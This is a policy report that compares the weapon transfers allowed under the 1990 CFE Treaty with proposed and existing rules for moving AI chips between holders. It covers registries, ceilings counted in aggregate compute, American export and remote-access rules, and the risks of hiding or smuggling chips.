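Destroying old tanks did little to limit NATO's ability to attack, but the treaty required NATO to destroy relatively few weapons anyway. According to one American estimate from before ratification, on the Federation of American Scientists site, NATO had to destroy about 3,700 weapons, excluding East German ones, or 6 percent of its arsenal, while the Warsaw Pact had to destroy over 34,600, or more than 30 percent. The Senate committee thought a large violation would involve some 20,000 weapons, enough to equip about 25 divisions. By that measure, whether NATO scrapped a thousand M47s or a thousand M60s made little difference to the balance in Europe.

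It mattered more to people who wanted disarmament to continue. In March 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed three stages of cuts, the last of which would give both sides' forces "a strictly defensive character". The treaty fell far short of that. By mid-1991, according to the administration's written answers to the Senate, no participant in the follow-on talks had proposed further cuts in equipment or shown any interest in them.

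Governments nonetheless cut their weapons well below the limits in later years. According to NATO, the treaty has led to the reduction or destruction of about 60,000 weapons since 1992, and the two groups together held fewer than 25,000 tanks, against a limit of 40,000. The transfers did not prevent these cuts, and they affected which weapons survived more than how many.

### The case for the transfers

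The legal defence is strong. In 1991 the Defense Department told Senator Larry Pressler, who had asked about exports of surplus weapons, that the treaty's rule on transfers within a group was "the basis for the NATO Transfer of Equipment Plan". Its reply is on the Federation of American Scientists website.

Every signatory had accepted the provision, and the eastern states could have used it too, but in practice it benefited NATO much more. The eastern states had just dissolved their alliance and assigned their whole allowance, so they had little opportunity to share a surplus. In late 1991 they apparently had no plans to transfer anything.

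The practical defence of the transfers, given in the inspectors' history on the Federation of American Scientists website, is that they spared donors the cost of destroying the weapons and modernised and standardised allied armies. Both groups still met their limits.

The transfers saved little money, but the four southern allies that received M60s benefited from standardisation. Greece and Turkey, however, also received Leopard 1s from Germany and the Netherlands, so each had to maintain at least two kinds of tank.

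The negotiators deliberately allowed the transfers, partly to let each group of states modernise, so "evasion" is the wrong word. Critics have a better case against the rule itself, which let governments promote the treaty as disarmament while using it to re-equip their allies.

### The Soviet weapons east of the Urals

The Soviet Union kept far more weapons from destruction by moving them out of the treaty area before it signed. Around the time of the signing, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* put the number at at least 15,000 tanks, 25,000 other armoured vehicles and 15,000 to 20,000 heavy artillery pieces. The total of 55,000 to 60,000 weapons was at least thirteen times as many as NATO transferred. The foundation, a conservative American think-tank, warned that Moscow could rush them back in a crisis and accused NATO of ignoring the threat.

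The move did not break the treaty, because the amount a state had to reduce depended on what it held at signature or later. The Senate committee said it was "not assigning blame", and thought the only practical way to stop the move would have been to finish the negotiations sooner. The United States had trouble tracking the equipment as it left, because much of it came from disbanded units or covered storage and analysts could not easily tell when particular items had gone.

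The argument grew worse because Moscow also left about 5,500 tanks, guns and ACVs that had stayed in Europe out of its declaration. It claimed that the treaty did not cover the 3,738 of these in naval infantry and coastal defence units, but all 21 other signatories rejected this. The undeclared weapons and the move east of the Urals together held up ratification in every signatory country. The American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed on a settlement in Lisbon on 1 June 1991, and all the parties endorsed it on 14 June.

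The settlement legally bound Moscow to make extra cuts to match the weapons in its naval units. For the weapons beyond the Urals, Moscow made only a political declaration, promising to eliminate at least 14,500 of them, including 6,000 tanks, within the forty-month reduction period. It also promised not to build a strategic reserve from the withdrawn equipment or store it in sets ready for military units.

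The 14,500 weapons were about a quarter of the Heritage Foundation's estimate, and treaty inspectors had no right to go east of the Urals to count them. The American administration said satellites and other intelligence would give enough warning if the weapons started to return. General Galvin told the Senate committee it would take months to mobilise and train forces with them.

The United States had a similar opportunity on a smaller scale and did not take it. Before signing the treaty, it sent 836 tanks from its European stocks to the Gulf: 616 M1A1s for its own forces and 220 M60A3s for Gulf allies. According to an answer to Congress on the Federation of American Scientists site, the administration committed to counting them toward NATO's reduction liability as if they were still in Europe, even though none would return. This standard was stricter than Moscow's, but Washington could accept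 it more easily because it could pass much of its liability to allies.

### The 700 tanks for Egypt

GAO's 1993 list of surplus American arms includes 700 M60A1 tanks, originally costing $247 million, for Egypt. It gives their status as "Delivered under Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty", without explanation.

Egypt was not a party to the treaty, and the American law on treaty transfers covered only NATO members, so the note cannot mean that Egypt received the tanks on the same legal basis as Greece or Turkey. In fiscal year 1990, which ended seven weeks before the treaty was signed, the Defense Department notified Congress of the gift under the older surplus law.

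The gift also could not have counted as a reduction. In its reply to Pressler, the department said that the treaty allowed exports to countries outside it but did not let a state use them to meet its obligations. The United States also seems not to have used the exemption for weapons awaiting export. According to the Senate committee, Belgium was the only NATO member to declare any such weapons, and it declared 38 aircraft.

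The tanks' effect on the American liability depends on where they came from and when they left, and GAO records neither. If they left Europe before signature, they were not counted unless the United States added them back, as it did with the tanks sent to the Gulf. If they left later, the United States still owed reductions for them. If they came from outside Europe, they did not affect its liability. The note may be shorthand for tanks that the planned cuts in Europe had made surplus.

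### Can one standard cover all three?

The table compares the three cases. The Soviet total is the Heritage Foundation's estimate.

| | Transfers within NATO | Soviet move east of the Urals | Tanks for Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons moved | 4,206 | 55,000–60,000 | 700 |
| Did the treaty allow it? | Yes | Yes, before signature | Yes, but not as a reduction |
| Did it lower the owner's liability? | Yes | Yes | Only if the tanks left Europe before signature and went uncounted |
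| Did treaty limits and inspections still apply? | Yes, except in south-eastern Turkey | No | No |
| Destruction linked to the move | Recipients reduced 4,168 weapons, some of which they already owed | Moscow pledged to eliminate at least 14,500 | None recorded |

All three transfers are acceptable if judged only by whether they were legal, but not if judged only by whether usable weapons survived. The Egyptian tanks, however, might have survived without the treaty.

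The Soviet Union and NATO had the same motive, to save weapons from the treaty's destruction requirements. The Senate committee's report said that NATO had to finish its transfers on time "if destruction of this equipment is to be avoided".

Given the treaty's aims, a more useful test is whether a government could still use the weapons for an attack in Europe after they had left the count. The Soviet weapons do worst on this test. They still belonged to the same country and were no longer subject to limits or inspection, although distance and the 1991 pledge reduced the danger. Most of NATO's transferred weapons pass because they remained under a ceiling and open to inspection. Any that went to south-eastern Turkey do not clearly pass because Turkey could have brought them back, although its ceiling would then have applied to them.

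The tanks sent to Egypt posed little threat to Europe, so their transfer was also consistent with the treaty's aim of security in Europe. It was harder to reconcile with the wider hope of disarmament, because it added to the weapons in the Middle East. In July 1991 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, said in Paris that they would not transfer conventional arms in circumstances that undermined stability. The American administration maintained that arms sales to the region did not always endanger peace.

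### What the 1999 agreement would have changed

Limits on two opposing groups made less and less sense as former Warsaw Pact states prepared to join NATO. Talks on adapting the treaty began in Vienna in January 1997, and Falkenrath wrote in *CFE Treaty* that their aim was to end the treaty's "bloc-to-bloc character". The parties signed the Agreement on Adaptation in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. It never entered into force, because NATO's members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova.

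Under the 1990 treaty, a NATO state could raise its ceiling by drawing on the alliance's unassigned allowance, without any ally lowering its own. The 1999 agreement would have abolished the groups and their shared allowances. A state that wanted a higher ceiling would have needed one or more other parties, from either former group, to lower theirs by the same amount. Between five-yearly review conferences, no state could have raised its ceilings by more than 150 tanks, 250 ACVs and 100 artillery pieces without the consent of all the others. Separate territorial ceilings would have limited the ground weapons on each state's territory, including those of foreign forces.

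The new national ceilings would also have been lower. According to the Arms Control Association's figures from the negotiations, NATO's proposed ceilings for ground weapons, including those for Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, added up to 70,412, about 11 percent less than before. The American tank ceiling would have fallen from 4,006 to 1,812. But the nineteen countries held only 58,128 ground weapons at the start of 1999, so the alliance as a whole could still have added more than 12,000.

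The 1999 agreement's stricter rules on raising ceilings would have done little to stop transfers like those of the 1990s. Greece and Turkey received 1,857 tanks without needing higher ceilings, because they destroyed old tanks or had room under their existing ceilings. An ally could still have replaced an M47 with an M60A3 under the new rules, since each would have counted as one tank.

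## What rules exist or have been proposed for moving AI chips between holders?

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits AI chips. The most complete draft of such a treaty would let members transfer chips to each other with approval, and its articles on chips set no national ceilings. The United States wrote national ceilings into its export rules in January 2025 but withdrew them before anyone had to comply.

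Proposals for agreements on AI usually limit chips because chips are easier to count than anything else that goes into an AI system. Companies train the most capable systems on thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips built for training or running AI models, and very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, which is a problem for the more direct approach of limiting what AI systems can do.

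### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their November 2025 draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require approval and monitoring.

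To enforce these limits on what members do with chips, inspectors would have to know where the chips are, so Article V requires members to gather almost all of them in facilities declared to the agreement's technical body. The duty applies to any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A set with a large amount of accelerator memory can also fall under the rule.

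Members would have 120 days to find these chips, consolidate them and submit a register of their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Members would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. The CFE Treaty's declarations had no serial numbers, so inspectors could track individual items between holders more easily with this register.

Private companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller sets of chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. The technical body could also tell a member to consolidate its chips further if they were in too many places to monitor.

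### How would a member pass chips to another?

Suppose a British company wants to sell 1,000 surplus H100s to a Japanese one, and both countries are members. Under Article V(6), Britain must notify the technical body at least 14 days before the chips move, and they may not move until the body approves. The two governments then agree with the body on the route, custody and receipt, and inspectors may watch. Because 1,000 chips are well above the threshold, they must go into a declared facility in Japan, and both countries must record the change in their registers.

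Article VI(4) would set a presumption of approval for sales and transfers of chips within or between member states, and of refusal for those to anyone outside. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter rule for chipmaking machines, which one member could transfer to another only with the unanimous approval of the agreement's Executive Council. They reason that chips usually last only a few years, whereas a country that built a chip industry as a member and then withdrew could keep producing chips for much longer.

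The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this would let China block the sale from Britain to Japan. Russia could not block the transfer of American tanks to Greece, because NATO's members only had to notify the other parties.

The draft is less clear about small sales. Article V(6) requires notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", which would include a single chip. But Article V(2) lets members keep small sets of chips outside declared facilities and requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. According to the commentary, the draft does not require every sale to be registered. The notice rule probably applies only to chips from declared facilities, but the text should make this explicit.

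### What happens to old chips?

Under Article V(7), broken, defective, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until the technical body has arranged for their destruction to be certified. Members may not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. The rule prevents a member from writing chips off as scrap and continuing to use them. The CFE Treaty had a similar rule for tanks awaiting destruction.

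However, the draft's articles on chips contain no equivalent of a reduction liability. They set no national ceiling and no total for any group of members, so a country that received 1,000 newer chips would not have to destroy any old ones. The donor would not have to destroy its surplus either, and could leave it in a declared facility under monitoring.

The closest provision to a cap on the total number of AI chips is Article VI(7), which lets the Executive Council limit how many factories make each year. The limit is meant to leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest expansion. But no article on chips requires owners to destroy the chips they replace, so "replacements" could add to the stock. The draft describes many of its numbers as best guesses and leaves much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would have to write.

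### Registries and tracking in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals, including this draft. Their tables record which measures each one contains:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chips from production | 6 |
| Reports on how holders use their chips | 5 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
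| Inspections of chip factories | 3 |
| Limits on chip production | 2 |
| Consolidation of chips in monitored facilities | 1 |

A location register is thus close to standard, but only the 2025 draft would also require consolidation. None of the measures in the tables sets a ceiling on what a country may hold or requires it to destroy old chips when it receives new ones. However, the comparison covers only verification and enforcement, so a proposal could contain a ceiling that the tables leave out.

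Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new accelerator from the factory to a monitored facility and, by default, refuse transfers out of the monitored system. They do not specify the terms on which one lawful holder could transfer chips to another within that system. Their tracking is meant to keep chips where inspectors can monitor them, and a transfer between two monitored facilities doesn't threaten that.

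A register would also have to start from incomplete information. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its search for large data centres located buildings housing only about 15 percent of the total. Governments could find many more, since they can demand sales records and inspect sites, but the first register would depend heavily on what owners declared.

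*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers two ways of keeping track of AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips did not leave. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Inspections could begin immediately, but the second method would need new chips or an added processor, with better protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

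Cameras that watch for departing chips would also record lawful transfers, so inspectors would need a way to distinguish them from unlawful ones. The 14-day notice in the later draft, which Scher also co-wrote, would help them do this.

Scher and Thiergart treat export controls as an aid to verification. If controls keep AI chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to take part for an agreement to work. Spreading surplus chips to many new members would have the opposite effect, even if every transfer was lawful and on the register.

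### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to imposing national ceilings on chips with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence or an exemption to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and it sorted countries into tiers.

A US interim final rule on export controls capped each non-allied country at 50,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator, but set no national cap for allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on export controls*. A government could double its country's cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. The cap did not apply to companies that Washington had vetted and granted "validated end-user" status, which came with security requirements.

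The figure of 50,000 is converted from the rule's actual unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824, and 50,000 of them come to about 791 million. If a country had chosen chips that were twice as fast, it could have bought only half as many. The CFE Treaty made no such adjustment and counted every tank as one.

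These caps also differed from the treaty's ceilings in other ways. They limited purchases by some companies, not a country's total holdings, so a country with several validated buyers could have had far more than 50,000 chips. One country could get a larger quota without another giving up part of its own. The United States put no limit on its own chips.

A holder also could not have avoided the caps by buying through an ally. The licensing requirements applied to re-exports and transfers within a country as well as to exports from the United States, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A Japanese company with spare chips would therefore have needed an American licence or an exemption to pass them to a company in a capped country.

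Companies were to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Three days earlier, after protests from industry and American allies, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The department did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months, which left companies unsure whether parts of it still applied. The repeal notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, confirms that the rule had "never been enforced". No country reached its cap, so nobody knows how governments and companies would have behaved if one had.

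### American export rules in force

The same rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tightened the remaining controls. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but it covers the same chips.

The United States already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it also required one to send them anywhere to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list because buyers there might pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in these five countries, subject to monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates,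 with an exception for deals that involve only certain pre-approved companies.

Elsewhere, holders can transfer chips much more freely. A German company could sell used accelerators to a Japanese one without an American licence, provided that the buyer had no parent company in a restricted country and would not rent large amounts of computing power to companies with such a parent. No national quota would apply, and neither company would have to destroy anything.

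The rule's main innovation is its control on renting. A data centre anywhere in the world must now use chips supplied under licence if it provides companies from the embargoed countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 760 H100s, roughly 47 times the threshold for a declared facility in the 2025 draft. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the chips' combined processing speed, and that data centres that share work over a network count as one. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt.

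This control can apply to chips that never move. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers needs a new American authorisation if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. A tank has to be where its crew is, but a company can use a chip on another continent, so a rule that covered only shipments would miss many of the ways chips change hands.

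Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to give enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The details may still change, because the government is accepting comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal are open to challenge.

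The United States relaxed its policy on direct sales to China and Macau in January 2026. It now reviews licence applications for certain advanced chips individually, rather than presuming it will refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition is that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The cap therefore rises with American sales and does not depend on how many chips Chinese companies already have.

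## Would redistributing AI accelerators repeat the problem?

Redistributing AI accelerators would repeat the CFE Treaty's problem, probably in a worse form, if an agreement counted them one by one as the treaty counted tanks. A hypothetical exchange between two states illustrates the size of the effect. Their stocks are invented, but the chip speeds come from the manufacturer.

State A has 100,000 more H100s than its ceiling allows. State B is at its ceiling with 300,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. A can destroy its surplus or give it to B, which must then destroy 100,000 of its own chips.

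An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, and an A100 about 312. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 on its H100 product page, with an asterisk. NVIDIA (2020) explains in a data sheet for A100 servers that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a technique that skips some calculations involving zeros. NVIDIA's A100 data sheet lists 312 without sparsity and 624 with it. Halving the H100's advertised speed makes it comparable to the A100's 312, so one H100 equals about 3.2 A100s.

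The table gives aggregate compute in H100-equivalents, so a stock of chips with the combined speed of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000. The table excludes the chips that A keeps under its ceiling.

| What happens | Chips left | Aggregate compute left | Fall in number | Fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 400,000 | 194,600 | | |
| A destroys its surplus | 300,000 | 94,600 | 25% | 51% |
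| A gives it to B, which destroys 100,000 A100s | 300,000 | 163,100 | 25% | 16% |
| A gives it to B, which has headroom and destroys nothing | 400,000 | 194,600 | 0% | 0% |

If the agreement counts chips, A's gift to B lowers the total as much as destroying the chips would. But the gift preserves more than two-thirds of the compute that A would otherwise have destroyed. B still has 300,000 chips, and their combined speed is 72 percent higher.

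How much the gift matters depends on the size of the training runs an agreement bans. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations. With its chips working together at half their rated speed, B could finish a run of that size in about six hours before the gift and three and a half hours after it. The gift makes little difference to this ban because B could break the limit within a day either way. It matters more under two proposals listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, which would ban runs above 10^27 operations. A run of that size would take B about eight months before the gift and less than five after it.

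### What chips have in common with tanks

A simple count ignores quality, which causes a large error for chips. Greece gained from its tank exchange if each newer tank was worth at least 1.3 old ones. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100, which is only one generation older, and NVIDIA claims that it trains a model the size of GPT-3 up to four times as fast. Chips with the same name can also differ in speed. The H100 NVL, a version that fits standard server slots, is about 16 percent slower than the H100 in the example.

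A recipient would also destroy its worst chips first, as NATO's members did with their tanks. B might even choose broken chips, since the 2025 draft counts them as working. If negotiators added a one-for-one exchange to that rule, B could destroy 100,000 broken A100s and receive 100,000 working H100s, and the amount of usable compute would not fall.

Redistribution would be even more harmful if B had room under its ceiling for the new chips, because B would not have to destroy anything. No government has yet operated under a ceiling on chips, but states would probably ask for ceilings well above their current holdings to leave room for growth. Even Scher and colleagues leave such room in their limit on chip production.

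Exempt places already attract demand for chips. *美眾院出手堵雲端漏洞 阻陸企遠端存取禁運AI晶片*, an article from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Chinese companies commonly rent Nvidia servers abroad because they cannot import the chips, and that their demand has sped up the building of AI data centres in South-East Asia. The Wall Street Journal uncovered one case in which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 barred chips in Indonesia under a deal worth about $100 million. *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish account of the case from Telepolis, reports that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

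The comparison with south-eastern Turkey is inexact because Turkey already had hundreds of tanks there before NATO's deliveries began. In Indonesia, the gap in the rules appears to have attracted chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A gap in an agreement on chips could therefore do more harm than the treaty's exemption did.

Allies could pool their chips as NATO's members pooled their tanks. Whether this favoured one side would depend on how the agreement grouped its members. The CFE Treaty allowed transfers only within a group. The 2025 draft has no groups, and China or the United States could veto a transfer that strengthened the other's allies, which makes one-sided rearmament less likely than under the treaty. An agreement built on America's current export rules, which treat countries differently according to their relations with Washington, would bring the problem back.

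### How chips differ from tanks

The United States lost the use of its M60 tanks when it gave them to Greece. A country that gave AI chips to an ally could rent them back over the internet, so its holdings would fall while its computing power stayed the same. If the agreement limited only holdings, this would make redistribution much more harmful.

American regulators left a similar gap open until recently. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access To Critical Technology* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department did not treat cloud computing as an export, and that companies had built their compliance systems on that understanding for nearly twenty years. In addition to the INF Tech case, Telepolis mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

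Renting does less damage if inspectors check what the chips are being used for. Under the 2025 draft, inspectors would monitor all the chips in a declared facility, no matter who was using them. A donor that rented its old chips back could use them for permitted work but not for a banned training run.

Unlike tank companies in twenty different countries, which cannot fight the same battle, chips in different places can also work on one task. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected advances in distributed training to let many data centres operate as one, and thought that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. A's surplus would fill twenty such sites. Spreading it among many small recipients would therefore offer less protection than spreading tanks did, and would give inspectors more places to watch.

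One possible technical remedy is for inspectors to restrict the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry text to users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to visit the site and keep monitoring it. B could then run existing AI systems on A's chips but could not easily add the chips to a training cluster.

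Redistributing AI chips is less harmful than redistributing tanks in one way, because chips last only a few years while tanks can serve for decades. A gift of chips therefore gives the recipient a shorter advantage, and a state that joined an agreement to get them and then left would soon need replacements.

But old chips can become more dangerous even as they lose commercial value. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, B's 300,000 A100s could do work that would have taken 2.7 million at the start. The draft would restrict research on such methods for this reason. Without that restriction, an agreement should not treat old accelerators as harmless, and destroying A100s would achieve more than destroying M47s did.

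Chips are also far easier to hide than tanks, which makes transferring them riskier. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that if nobody tried to conceal them, inspectors could find most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment in satellite images. A site with 1,000 is much harder to tell apart from a hospital or an office block, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. If a government hid its chips, inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

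Thieves or dishonest officials could steal accelerators during a shipment. If 1 percent of A's surplus, or 1,000 H100s, went missing on the way to B, the chips would fit in an ordinary building where they could be hidden. At half their rated speed, they could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks. By comparison, 1 percent of the tanks NATO transferred would have been about 25, too few to change the military balance in Europe.

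Smugglers already move chips on this scale. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s at their 2025 price of about $31,000 each. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill by Rounds that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from exporters who broke the rules, which suggests that lawmakers do not expect customs checks and company records to catch everything.

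### The case for passing chips on

Destroying A's surplus would be expensive. At the same 2025 price, 100,000 new H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, though used ones would be worth less. NATO probably saved only a few million dollars by giving tanks away instead of cutting them up. Tanks also have almost no civilian use, whereas a hospital or university could use A's chips for medical imaging or weather models.

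Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips but decided against it. They accept that destruction would give other states more time to respond if a government broke the agreement, because a country with no chips and no factories to make them might need a decade or more to rebuild. But they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and that the extra time is not clearly worth losing everything else the chips could do.

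Redistribution could also persuade smaller states to join. The draft's presumption against selling chips to non-members already gives countries a reason to sign, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Surplus chips would provide that access cheaply. NATO's southern members had a similar incentive to support the CFE Treaty because they received newer tanks for free under it.

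A recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips. Disabling them remotely may offer some protection, and four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a way to do this. The donor could also keep the chips at home and give the smaller state remote access. That state would get most of the benefit without owning hardware it could keep after leaving, but it might reasonably worry that the donor would cut off its access in a dispute.

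Inspectors would benefit if transfers brought scattered chips together. Suppose A keeps its surplus in twenty buildings and B has one large monitored data centre with spare room. Moving the chips there would remove twenty sites from the inspection list, and if B broke the rules, someone could cut the power to all the chips from one place. The owners could keep using their chips remotely.

This argument fails if chips move in the other direction, from a few large sites to many small ones. NATO's transfers sent tanks outward from Germany towards the edges of the treaty area, which made a surprise attack in central Europe harder. Moving accelerators to the edge of a continent has no such advantage, since distance does little to stop people from using them.

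### Which rules would prevent the problem?

Each of the five possible rules in the table responds to something that happened under the CFE Treaty. Those marked "inference" come from the treaty's history and are not known to appear in any of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

| Rule | What happened under the treaty | Who proposes it for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings in aggregate compute | An M47 and an M60A3 each counted as one tank | The withdrawn American caps limited purchases this way; ceilings on holdings are an inference |
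| A group total that falls with every transfer | NATO's unused allowance absorbed surplus weapons | Inference |
| Destruction of equal compute | Recipients took 1,274 ACVs and had to destroy only 57 | Inference |
| Limits on remote use | Moscow kept weapons it had moved beyond the limits | American lawmakers and regulators |
| No exempt territory | Turkey's south-east had no ceiling and no inspections | Scher and colleagues, for member states |

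Ceilings on aggregate compute would solve the problem in the worked example. B's ceiling would be 94,600 H100-equivalents, so it would have to give up about 3.2 A100s for each H100 it accepted. It could exchange its whole stock for 94,600 H100s, and A would have to destroy the other 5,400. Aggregate compute would fall by 51 percent, the same as if A had destroyed everything. B could still modernise by replacing its A100s with a smaller number of H100s that provide the same compute.

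The unit would need regular revision. The draft measures clusters by their speed on 16-bit numbers, but the H100 can also train on 8-bit numbers at twice that speed, and the A100 does not support that format. For a developer who trains this way, one H100 is worth more than six A100s, rather than 3.2. Memory also affects what a chip can do, so the draft applies a second test to memory. Negotiators would still have an easier time with chips than with tanks, because no tank manufacturer publishes a comparable measure of fighting power.

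Existing proposals to limit processing speed would restrict what someone could do with transferred chips, but they would not stop a country from accumulating them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would ban activities that use more than 10^19 operations per second, equal to about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would set the limit at 10^20.

Lowering the group's total limit with every transfer would prevent allies from using unused allowance to keep surplus weapons indefinitely. It would work only if the limit started close to the group's actual holdings. If NATO's limit of 20,000 tanks had fallen by one for each of the 2,450 transferred, it would have ended at 17,550. The alliance had only 14,156 tanks in November 1995, so the rule would not have forced it to destroy any more. It would have left less room for a later build-up, but it might also have led donors to seek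 ways to share weapons without recording a transfer. With chips, donors could do this easily by renting them out.

The closest existing idea is a limit on chip production, which two of the eight proposals include. It would slow the growth of the world's stock but would not affect existing chips.

Recipients could be required to destroy as much compute as they receive, even if they are below their limits. A one-for-one rule for armoured vehicles would have raised the number that NATO's recipients had to destroy from 57 to 1,274, assuming they still accepted all the gifts. Turkey, which received 534 vehicles and destroyed five, might have accepted fewer under that rule.

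The rule has the same weakness for chips. To accept all of A's surplus, B would have to destroy about 317,000 A100s, which is more than it owns. It would get newer equipment but no more computing power, so it would have little reason to join an agreement. A compromise would require recipients to destroy half as much compute as they receive. B would then scrap about 158,500 A100s, and aggregate compute would fall by 26 percent, close to the 25 percent implied by a simple chip count. Inspectors would also have to test chips before giving credit for destroying them, or recipients would hand in broken ones.

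**Limits on remote use** have the most political support. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access as it does exports. The rule the department issued in November already covers large rentals. It would probably have covered INF Tech's deal, since 2,300 chips would be about three times its threshold even if each were no faster than an H100.

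Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud computing providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, said China should not be able to avoid export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reports might reveal some cases, but providers would have little reason to look closely at valuable customers.

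These American measures are meant to keep computing power from rivals, so they would not stop a donor from renting back the chips it gave an ally. An international agreement could prevent this by counting rented compute against the user's ceiling and also requiring the holder to declare it. This is an inference, and the rule would be hard to enforce if a user split its work among many small providers. Without limits on cloud access, non-members could also rent monitored chips in member states. Koopmanschap and Barten list a restriction on such access among the measures in the 2025 draft, but the draft's commentary mentions a ban only as a possible further step.

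A rule against exempt territory is hard to apply completely. Scher and colleagues would require members to declare every large set of chips anywhere in their jurisdiction, so no region would be exempt as south-eastern Turkey was under the CFE Treaty. But they would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, partly because armies and intelligence agencies may not accept full monitoring of their data centres. If donors could send surplus chips to these sites, the lighter checks would create a new exemption. An agreement could prevent this by allowing transfers only to facilities under full inspection, though that is again an inference.

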